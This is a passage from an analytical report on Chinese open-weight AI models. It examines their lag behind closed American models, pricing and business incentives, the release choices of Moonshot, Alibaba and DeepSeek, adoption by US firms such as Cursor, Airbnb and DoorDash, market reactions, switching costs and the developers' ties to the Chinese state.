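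Perhaps more surprisingly, the gap has not grown. Lambert expected American companies' far greater computing power to widen their lead, especially from the second half of 2025. Distillation may partly explain why it did not. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed developers could still pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which a developer does not get when other people run its weights.

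Slower releases could also widen the gap. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes unnamed people who say that Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

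The time between releases matters because a model falls one day further behind every day until a better one replaces it. Suppose each new flagship is three months behind at release. If the next one comes after six months, the lag grows from three months to nine and averages six. If it comes after twelve months, the lag grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. Competition between the Chinese companies reduces this effect, because another company may release a better model in the meantime, but the new chip rule affects all of them.

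### Whether months are the right unit

A lag in months shows how old the matched closed model is, but not how much better the newest one is. When the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, Mozilla's 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the length doubled every 2.75 months, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long. If the ratio stayed at 1.74 despite the faster doubling, the lag would fall to 2.2 months, and open-weight models would appear to be catching up although their relative position had not changed.

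When progress comes in jumps, a small difference in score can also change the measured lag by months. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the frontier stayed close to that level until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November. By early March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.7. An open-weight model that exactly matched GPT-5 in late April would be about eight and a half months behind by Raschka's method. If it scored slightly higher, it would be only about five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro would be the first closed model to have reached that score. This may explain part of the gap between CAISI's and Epoch's estimates. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5 and noted that GPT-5 was eight months old, whereas Epoch counts from the last day on which the frontier was not significantly better.

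Index points avoid this problem, but they have no everyday meaning. Testers also have to keep changing the scale, because models eventually solve nearly all of an old test; one such change lowered K3's score from 57 to 44. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore compares models separately for each era of benchmarks. On the tests of the GPT-4 era, DeepSeek-V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024, on a scale where the best result is 100. By then OpenAI had previewed o1, and competition had shifted to reasoning, where the open-weight models were behind again.

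## Why competing Chinese companies give their models away

Chinese companies regularly let anyone download models that are only months behind the frontier, even though such models are expensive to make. Access to a model is hard to sell in China because so many companies offer something similar. Publishing the weights can attract users and recruits, and it lets other people run the model on their own chips.

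### A crowded market with low prices

DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024, when it offered its V2 model at 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. OpenAI was charging $10 per million input tokens for GPT-4 Turbo. V2's compressed attention cache let each chip serve more users, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the price was still slightly above cost. Within about two weeks, ByteDance priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan, Alibaba cut the input price of one Qwen model by 97%, to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two smaller models free.

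Those three companies could subsidize cheap models with money from their other businesses, but start-ups could not. 01.AI, once among China's most prominent AI start-ups, stopped training very large models and by March 2025 was selling services built on DeepSeek's models.

Prices for Chinese models were still low in early 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, attributes this partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software, which Beijing tries to overcome with subsidies. By Luong's measure, which assumes three tokens read for every one written, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, cost $4.81.

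The companies also compete for staff. DeepSeek had only about 300 employees in September 2026, when the financial news service Zhitong Caijing reported that ByteDance, Xiaomi and other rivals had hired away some of its researchers. DeepSeek announced that it would recruit another 150 people, and part of its new funding was meant to attract and keep staff.

Attention may be even scarcer, since there are far more open-weight models than closed ones and only the most successful get much use, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. Many customers set up a model that is good enough and never replace it, so a company that releases second may find that customers have already chosen another model. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, Alibaba responded in less than two weeks with three new open-weight models, according to *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance*.

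### What a company gets for its weights

Many foreign organisations will not send their data to a server in China. If they can download the weights, they can use the model without doing so, and the Chinese developer gains users it could not have reached through its own API. These users pay the developer nothing at first. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, developers hope to benefit indirectly, because a large user base may later buy their other products and services.

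Publishing a model also lets other companies supply the chips to run it. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* explains that a reseller passes customers' requests on to Moonshot, whereas a host such as Together AI or DigitalOcean runs Kimi K3 on its own hardware and bears the cost of every answer. More than ten companies resold or hosted K3. Hosting was especially useful to Moonshot after K3's launch, because hosts could serve customers for whom Moonshot had no chips.

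Outsiders improve published models too. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models made by other people by March 2026. Most of these are probably of little use to Alibaba, but Lambert notes that Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the model researchers use to try out new ideas. When a university group publishes a better way to train a Qwen model, Alibaba gets a method already tested on its own design without paying for the experiment.

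Researchers at these companies see open releases as a way to gain standing in the field, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Liang said in a 2024 interview that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that this helps a company attract them. But publishing can also help competitors hire them away, since ByteDance can find recruits in a technical report's author list.

### How the companies make money

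Alibaba has the easiest way to profit from a free model. It rents out computing power, and its cloud division had revenue of 118 billion yuan, about $16 billion, in the year to March 2025. A business can start with a small Qwen model for free, then pay Alibaba for the chips to run it, help adapting it, or access to a larger model. Alibaba names the computer maker HP and the drug company AstraZeneca among its customers.

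DeepSeek has no cloud business. The hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its research until June 2026. Liang put 20 billion yuan into the first funding round, about two-fifths of the total, according to Zhitong Caijing. DeepSeek sells API access and has installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, but it has had less need than its rivals to show a profit.

Moonshot's revenue comes from API sales and subscriptions. ChinaTechNews's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that its annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, or roughly $25 million a month. By September investors valued the company at $50 billion, about 167 times its June annual recurring revenue and more than twelve times its value in late 2025. China Money Network's *Moonshot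 AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that Moonshot has filed confidentially to sell about $3 billion of shares in Hong Kong. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, puts the listing in the first quarter of 2027. Until Moonshot publishes a prospectus, its revenue figures come from unnamed sources.

Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu earned more than four-fifths of its revenue by installing models on clients' own machines. MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps, such as a companion chatbot and a video generator, and made most of its sales outside China. In their prospectuses, both companies reported losses of more than nine times their revenue, though much of MiniMax's loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of its investors'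 shares.

| Company | Main income | Revenue and loss | Valuation or money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud services | Cloud revenue of $16 billion in the year to March 2025 | About $380 billion for the whole group, December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | API sales, with funding from its founder and investors | Not published | 615.5 billion yuan (about $88 billion), reported in November 2026 |
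| Moonshot | API sales and subscriptions | Revenue of $300 million a year at the June 2026 rate; loss not published | $50 billion, September 2026 |
| Zhipu | Installing models for Chinese clients | 2024: revenue of 312 million yuan, loss of 2.96 billion yuan | $66 billion on the stock market, September 2026 |
| MiniMax | Consumer apps and API sales | January–September 2025: revenue of $53 million, loss of $512 million | Raised $619 million in its share offering |

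Investors in Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are paying for future growth, which gives the companies a reason to keep releasing impressive models but also to start charging for them.

### What rivals take from a release

Moonshot built Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published design. Its technical report describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's, with the same compressed attention but with 384 experts per layer instead of 256 and 64 attention heads instead of 128. Moonshot tested the larger number of heads and found that it reduced the model's error by only about 1%, while adding 83% to the arithmetic needed to run the model on long texts.

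DeepSeek's release therefore saved Moonshot much of the work of finding a design, so Moonshot could use its limited computing power to test changes. It also saved work for the hosts, whose V3 software needed few changes to run K2 because Moonshot had deliberately kept the two models compatible.

DeepSeek later benefited in turn when it trained V4 with the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot had already proved on K2.

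A similarity between two companies' models does not prove that one borrowed from the other. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean forum for software developers, compares two parts of Qwen4-Max with earlier research. One is a lookup table for short runs of tokens, which resembles a DeepSeek method called Engram. The other is a widened path for information between layers. Alibaba's launch post doesn't cite that research, and 박 concludes that nobody can tell whether the methods are the same.

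Because of this exchange, a company that stops publishing while the others continue risks losing customers to a free model of similar quality. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. If several companies closed their models at once, the pressure to publish would weaken, and each would lose a source of free research.

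### Signs of retreat

Alibaba had nearly always kept its Max models closed, so releasing Qwen4-Max without weights in November 2026 was in line with its usual practice, even though it looks like the clearest retreat from openness. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba's top models had been closed since late 2025. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba unveiled on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after Kimi K3. Alibaba published its weights within a week, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release as an answer to Moonshot. The downloadable version handled only text, while the paid one could also read images.

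With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba returned to giving away its small and medium models and selling its largest. This suits a cloud company because if it published its largest model, any other cloud provider could run it and compete for the same customers. Small free models mostly attract people who may later need a bigger one.

Moonshot still publishes its flagships but has tightened the terms. Under K2's licence, very large users only had to credit the model. Under K3's, a business that sells access to models must negotiate a commercial agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. The threshold counts all revenue, not just sales of K3, so every large cloud company is above it.

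Moonshot has already signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller platforms. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from K3, according to a Reuters report relayed by China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). K3 cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A customer whose application read three million tokens and wrote one million would therefore pay

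3 × $3 + $15 = $24,

and at 30% Moonshot would receive $7.20 without using any of its own chips. If it served the customer itself, it would keep the whole $24 but pay for the computing. Several independent hosts charge almost the same as Moonshot, which is odd, because their costs differ and any of them could undercut the others. 华尔街见闻 found no evidence that Moonshot sets their prices.

Higher prices are the weakest sign of the three. On Luong's blend, K3 cost $6 per million tokens, five times as much as K2.5 and more than GPT-5.2 cost in January. K3 uses about three times as many parameters per token as K2.5, so some of the increase reflects the cost of running it. The rest may reflect strong demand or a wider profit margin. In October Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro at $4 on the same blend, a third less than K3. Alibaba charged 25% less for input text with Qwen4-Max than with its predecessor.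 Qwen4-Max also needs fewer tokens, and on Alibaba's own test of office work the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

### A lasting choice or a stage

One view is that companies publish weights while they are behind and need attention, and stop when they have something to protect. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept those of GPT-3, and its later open-weight models have been weaker than its best closed ones. Luong cites reports from 2025 that Meta, until then the leading American publisher of weights, was considering keeping its next flagship closed. DeepSeek's new release policy also becomes much stricter once a model reaches the world frontier. DeepSeek cites safety, but a company that wanted to keep a valuable model to itself could give the same reason. Moonshot's planned share offering may also push it to stop publishing weights, since new shareholders will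 expect revenue to catch up with a $50 billion valuation.

The other view is that openness can be a business in itself, or a matter of conviction. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not close its models, because secrecy protects a company only temporarily when technology changes so fast, and the real advantage is a team that keeps learning. He still controls the company, so outside investors can't easily overrule him. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026, when it was already famous and had little need of publicity. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max doesn't fit the theory that companies close their models once they are ahead. It came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 on the rest.

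A company's access to chips explains these decisions better than its place in the rankings. Alibaba owns data centres and earns more when customers have to use them. Moonshot has too few chips and earns more when other companies pay to run its models. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 strengthens this incentive, because it appears not to cover foreign hosts that run downloaded weights.

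If this explanation is right, Alibaba will probably keep selling its largest models and giving away the rest, while Moonshot keeps publishing under licences that require large hosts to pay. But if Microsoft, Amazon and Google refuse to share revenue and their customers settle for models with freer licences, Moonshot will have much less reason to publish its next flagship. DeepSeek is harder to predict because it depends heavily on one man's convictions, and it has not yet had a model good enough to test them.

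## How the models spread abroad and what this costs American firms

Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, businesses abroad can build the model into their own products, often without paying the developer or telling their customers. This makes it hard to measure how far the models have spread, and even harder to estimate what they cost American AI companies.

### From download to product

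Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts open-weight models, offered it to customers. One of them was Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor and wanted a base for its next coding model. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team chose K2.5 after testing candidates on, among other things, their knowledge of programming and how well they predicted the company's own code.

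The team then trained K2.5 further, first on a large body of text, mostly code, and then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks in copies of the environment that Cursor's customers use. Anysphere released the result in March as Composer 2, and its announcement did not mention Kimi. Customers learned where the model came from only after an outside developer identified it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes one of Cursor's founders calling the omission "a miss".

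A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, according to TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*. That figure may be accurate, but it is a poor measure of how much of the finished model's ability came from Kimi, because the later training builds on abilities the base already had. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the arrangement with Fireworks was part of an authorised commercial partnership.

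Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer service. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said he preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for this work because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025)). But The Information reported that the same customer service agent also used OpenAI's newest models.

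The food-delivery company DoorDash also combines Chinese and American models. Its co-founder Andy Fang said in July 2026 that Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 together had beaten two Anthropic models used together in the company's tests, at a lower cost. DoorDash's software sends simpler work to Kimi, according to *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查* (杨, 2026). Anthropic keeps DoorDash as a customer but sells it fewer tokens.

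Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer, so their use of Chinese models would not show up in the developers' revenue. More companies are building products on these models. Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, an opinion article, reports that the American legal-software company Harvey has trained its first model on top of Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters has built one on Qwen at a reported cost of $40 million.

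### What the adoption figures count

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open-weight models in the year before November 2026, according to a congressional report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that Qwen alone had passed 700 million downloads by April.

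Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. An automated testing system may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company like Airbnb can serve all its customers from a single download. Luong notes that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had made from Qwen. Counts of derivatives include only models uploaded to the site, so they leave out Composer 2, whose weights Anysphere keeps private. Neither count covers closed models such as Claude, so the 41% is a share of open-weight downloads only.

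OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of competing models, counts tokens instead. The Chinese share there rose from about 1% in late 2024 to 30% in its best weeks by the end of 2025. Fedasiuk gives the same numbers as shares of "global AI workloads", but they appear to cover only OpenRouter. In July 2026 Chinese models held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The five came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and did not include Qwen, the leader in downloads.

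OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models and prices. Its figures leave out people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and companies that run downloaded weights themselves. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handled 58 trillion tokens a week in July 2026. Google alone reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, or about 300 trillion a week.

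Scientific papers offer another measure. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of models, using software trained to tell whether the authors had used a model or only mentioned it. Many papers test a long list of models against one another, so the clearest evidence of preference comes from papers that rely on a single family. In the first half of 2026, 44% of those papers used an open-weight family, and Chinese models made up 60.5% of that use. As a share of all single-family papers, that is

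0.44 × 0.605 ≈ 27%.

OpenAI's GPT models accounted for another 44%. Much of the Chinese models' share also comes from China. Dunivin estimates that 37% of single-family papers with Chinese institutional affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of papers with no observed link to China.

American companies were far ahead among people who use chatbots directly. Luong cites a RAND Corporation estimate that American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbot sites worldwide in August 2025. This is compatible with the OpenRouter figures because developers can switch models to save money without their apps' users noticing, while most chatbot users never compare prices per token.

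None of these figures is a share of all AI use. Calculating that share would require token counts from the closed companies' apps and APIs and from every private server that runs downloaded weights, and nobody has the counts from all those servers.

### What the same work costs

Suppose a company wants summaries of 250,000 support cases a day, as many as Airbnb produces, and pays for them through an API. If the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 200 for each case, it reads 750 million tokens a day and writes 50 million. At the prices Taboga lists for July 2026, the daily bill would be

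Kimi K3: 750 × $3 + 50 × $15 = $3,000

GPT-5.6 Sol: 750 × $5 + 50 × $30 = $5,250.

Choosing Kimi would save about $820,000 a year. At K3.1 Pro's prices of $2 and $10, the same work would cost $2,000 a day.

The table extends the example to other models. Its last column shows the cost of running each model through all the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Model | Country | Price per million tokens read / written | Example, per day | Full set of tests |
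|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $10 / $50 | $10,000 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $5 / $30 | $5,250 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $3 / $15 | $3,000 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | $2 / $6 | $1,800 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $1.40 / $4.40 | $1,270 | $712 |

The daily bills are calculated as if every model wrote the same amount, but K3 produced about 130 million tokens on the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Its tokens cost 40% to 50% less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet the tests cost only 29% less. It also wrote at less than half the speed.

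Chinese models are not always cheaper than American ones. xAI's Grok 4.5 cost less to test than either Chinese model. Chinese models had a much larger price advantage in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 at about one twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's o1-preview.

### How cheap substitutes could cut research budgets

An AI company pays for research and training before it sells anything, then recovers the money by charging customers more for answers than they cost to produce. If a rival publishes its model's weights, any host can run that model without having paid to develop it. Competition can then push prices down towards the cost of the chips plus any payment the licence requires, leaving the first company less to recover its spending.

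A hypothetical American company sells $10 billion worth of answers a year and spends $4 billion on the computing to produce them, leaving $6 billion for research and everything else. If a cheaper rival takes 30% of its business, revenue falls to $7 billion and computing costs fall to $2.8 billion, so it has $4.2 billion left. If it instead cuts prices by 30% to keep those customers, revenue also falls to $7 billion, but it still spends $4 billion to produce the same number of answers and has only $3 billion left.

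American firms are most likely to lose routine work, because a cheaper model can often do it well enough. An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. Their revenue would fall by less than 95%, since the hardest requests use more tokens and customers will pay more for them. But the two companies would have to recover most of their research costs from far fewer requests.

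So far, the market has grown fast enough that the leading American developers' traffic has risen even as their share has fallen. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter traffic going to closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Over the same period, their weekly traffic there rose from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, nearly forty times as much. This growth is evidence against the idea that cheap models had already taken away American companies' business, although token counts do not measure profit, and the companies might have earned still more without Chinese competition.

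### How markets reacted to R1 and K3

Stock markets fell by similar amounts after the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies lost the most. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared price changes from 24 to 27 January 2025 with those from 15 to 17 July 2026.

| Share or index | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
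| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

In Taboga's interpretation, investors took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, so they sold Nvidia shares. They took K3 as a sign that the market had another strong supplier charging the usual price. This was worst for Zhipu and MiniMax, which also sold models close to the frontier and had little other business. Alibaba, by contrast, has a cloud service and millions of customers as well as its own models.

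Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profits from one part of the AI industry to another without destroying them. Customers buy a service that includes software tools, reliable computing and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, none of which come with the model weights alone. Taboga compares this with the spread of free software such as Linux in the 1990s, when companies kept making money from databases, support and cloud computing.

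This account is reasonable, but the share prices are weak evidence for it. Both periods were during earnings seasons, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not try to separate the effects of these events from those of the models. Sales figures are a better test of the fear after R1 that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue instead rose from $44 billion in the period ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

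### The "two loops" argument

Luong, in a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that the lasting threat comes more from two cycles that strengthen each other than from lost sales. In the first, Chinese companies publish models, people around the world adapt them, and the companies learn from the results and release better ones. In the second, Chinese factories, warehouses and robots use AI and produce data about physical work that no one could collect from the internet. Developers use the data to improve the models, which can then do more of the work.

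Small models connect the two loops. A factory that inspects parts needs a small vision model trained on pictures from its own production line, and the first loop supplies many models to start from. In one of Luong's examples, a factory in Guangdong used its camera data to improve quality inspection and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Because such a model can run without the best chips, Luong argues that American export controls, which target the training of the largest models, barely affect the second loop.

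The first loop clearly exists, since Moonshot and DeepSeek use each other's methods. But American firms can benefit from it too, because when researchers publish an improvement to Qwen, OpenAI can read about it as easily as Alibaba can. Private use contributes even less to the loop. Airbnb's conversations with guests stay on American servers, so Alibaba cannot train on them.

The evidence for the second loop is thinner. The Guangdong factory shows that industrial data can improve an inspection system, but not that the data reaches a model developer or improves the next Qwen. Luong acknowledges that Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data, and quotes a co-founder of Zhipu who called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The second loop also hardly depends on foreign adoption, since Chinese factories could use Chinese models and collect data from them even if no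 American company downloaded Qwen. If Luong is right about industrial data, keeping Chinese models out of American products would do little to stop China from benefiting from that data.

### How hard it is to switch

In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that models could be a worse problem, because a company can rename a modified version of one and pass it on until nobody knows where it came from. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

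Companies' experience suggests that switching away from the Chinese models is usually fairly easy. DoorDash told investigators it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* reports that Qwen is one of 13 AI models Airbnb uses. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, and nothing obvious would stop it from moving back if prices changed.

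Switching is easiest when a company uses a model without training it further and sends it requests through an API. The engineers change the model's name in the software, adjust their instructions and rerun their tests. A company that has trained the model further must repeat that training on a new base model, as Anysphere would have to do with Composer 2, but it would keep its training data, practice tasks and tests. The Cursor team had already used its training recipe on a small Qwen model as well as on Kimi, so the recipe is not tied to one developer.

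Unlike telecoms equipment, downloaded weights also need no spare parts or updates from the supplier. Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of Kimi on an American server. It can withhold the next version or charge more for it, and the House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. An American company that lost access to new versions would still have a working model, but it would slowly fall behind newer ones.

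The dependence is more serious for American companies as a group than for any one of them. A company that can choose between Kimi, Qwen and GLM does not depend on Moonshot, but a decision in Beijing or Washington could cut off the next versions of all three at once. In the House report, six Chinese models rank ahead of the highest-ranked American open-weight model. Without new versions of the Chinese models, companies would have to accept a somewhat weaker model or pay for a closed one, and they would again rely on a few American suppliers. In their letter to DoorDash, the committee chairmen acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models partly to avoid that reliance (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

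Undisclosed models are a separate problem, because customers cannot replace a model they do not know they are using. Until the outside developer identified Kimi in Composer 2, a business that wanted to avoid Chinese models could have unknowingly bought one from an American company. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would not make replacing a model cheaper, but buyers would know which models they might have to replace.

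## The companies' ties to the Chinese state and military

If foreign businesses come to depend on Chinese models, Beijing can exploit this only to the extent that it controls their developers. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee wrote in November 2026 that the developers of the AI inside American businesses increasingly "answer to Beijing". But most of these developers are private companies, and the evidence for state control is much stronger in some areas than others.

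### What Beijing wants from AI

The August 2025 "AI+" plan from China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set targets for how widely people use AI rather than how capable it is. AI agents and smart devices are to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets may be easier to meet than they sound, because the smart devices include phones, computers and cars with AI in them.

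The cabinet also wants China to develop "internationally influential open-source projects". It promised to support open-source communities and encouraged universities to give students course credit for contributing. The plan doesn't name any AI company or order anyone to publish weights. A later plan for factories, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

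President Xi personally backed the policy in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. He also said that AI must always remain under human control, and criticised "overstretching the national security concept", presumably referring to American restrictions.

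Beijing is also trying to rely less on foreign technology. The AI+ plan calls for breakthroughs in AI chips, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House China committee that Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90%. The shift is partly due to American and Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's sales, so it doesn't prove that Chinese chips are now as good as Nvidia's. Even so, developers are adapting to them. The think tank CNAS (2026) noted that Zhipu's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, released in February 2026, is compatible with Huawei chips.

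### State money, electricity and vouchers

The House chairmen wrote that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. That description fits Zhipu, which has state investors and lost more than nine times its revenue in 2024. It fits DeepSeek less well, because Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for its research until June 2026.

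State-owned investors have since bought into DeepSeek, reportedly providing 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan in its second funding round. At the reported valuation, that would give them

0.27 × 105.5 / 615.5 ≈ 4.6%

of the company. Liang controls the vehicle that holds the new investors' shares, so the stake probably brings them few formal powers. It may still give officials a reason to take an interest in the company, and DeepSeek a reason to listen to them.

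Beijing has also set up a $138 billion national venture capital fund, but language model developers have to compete with other industries for the money. Chan lists robotics as one of the fund's main targets.

Cheap electricity probably matters less than it appears to. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. At 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, an AI chip drawing 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, would use about $920 of electricity a year, so halving the bill would save $460. Renting the chip for a year at $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3, would cost $17,520, so the subsidy is worth less than 3% of the rent. It is worth more for Huawei's systems, which need over twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing.

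Data centres in those three regions used only 20–30% of their capacity in 2025. The government had helped build computing power that few customers wanted, while companies such as Moonshot were looking for better chips abroad.

Other subsidies go to the users. According to Luong, Beijing helps businesses pay for API access and model licences, and some cities hand out vouchers. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan ($140 million), including 600 million for computing power and 300 million for the use of models. That could make a difference to a start-up's sales, but it is small next to the roughly 127 billion yuan a year that Alibaba alone had promised to invest. Nobody has published a reliable total for state support, so it is hard to say how much it lowers the price of Chinese models.

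### What officials can demand and what they are known to have done

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies may ask any company for help. The law tells the agencies to respect people's legal rights, but Chinese companies have no independent court where they can challenge a demand. American agencies can also make secret demands, but companies can challenge them before a judge, as Yahoo did unsuccessfully in 2007.

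No intelligence agency is publicly known to have used this law on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the company would have had to keep the request secret. It is safest to assume that the agencies could obtain anything a developer holds in China, including its customers' conversations, without outsiders finding out.

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the U.S. House Select Committee on the CCP, called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to American security. CyberScoop reported that the committee's evidence included DeepSeek's place in a state-sponsored innovation corridor in Hangzhou and its ties to Zhejiang Lab, a state-linked research institute. Many Hangzhou technology companies belong to the same corridor, so membership is weak evidence of who directs DeepSeek's work.

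The state's control over content is much better documented. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traces it through rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic images and text in 2022, and generative AI in 2023. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services, so registration is a routine part of launching a product. An American company that runs a downloaded Chinese model for American customers doesn't need to register, but the model's answers may still be censored.

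China has no general AI law. The legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Officials are adding duties through other laws. A July 2026 draft law on cyberbullying includes obligations to monitor AI content and cooperate with the government, according to Conventus Law.

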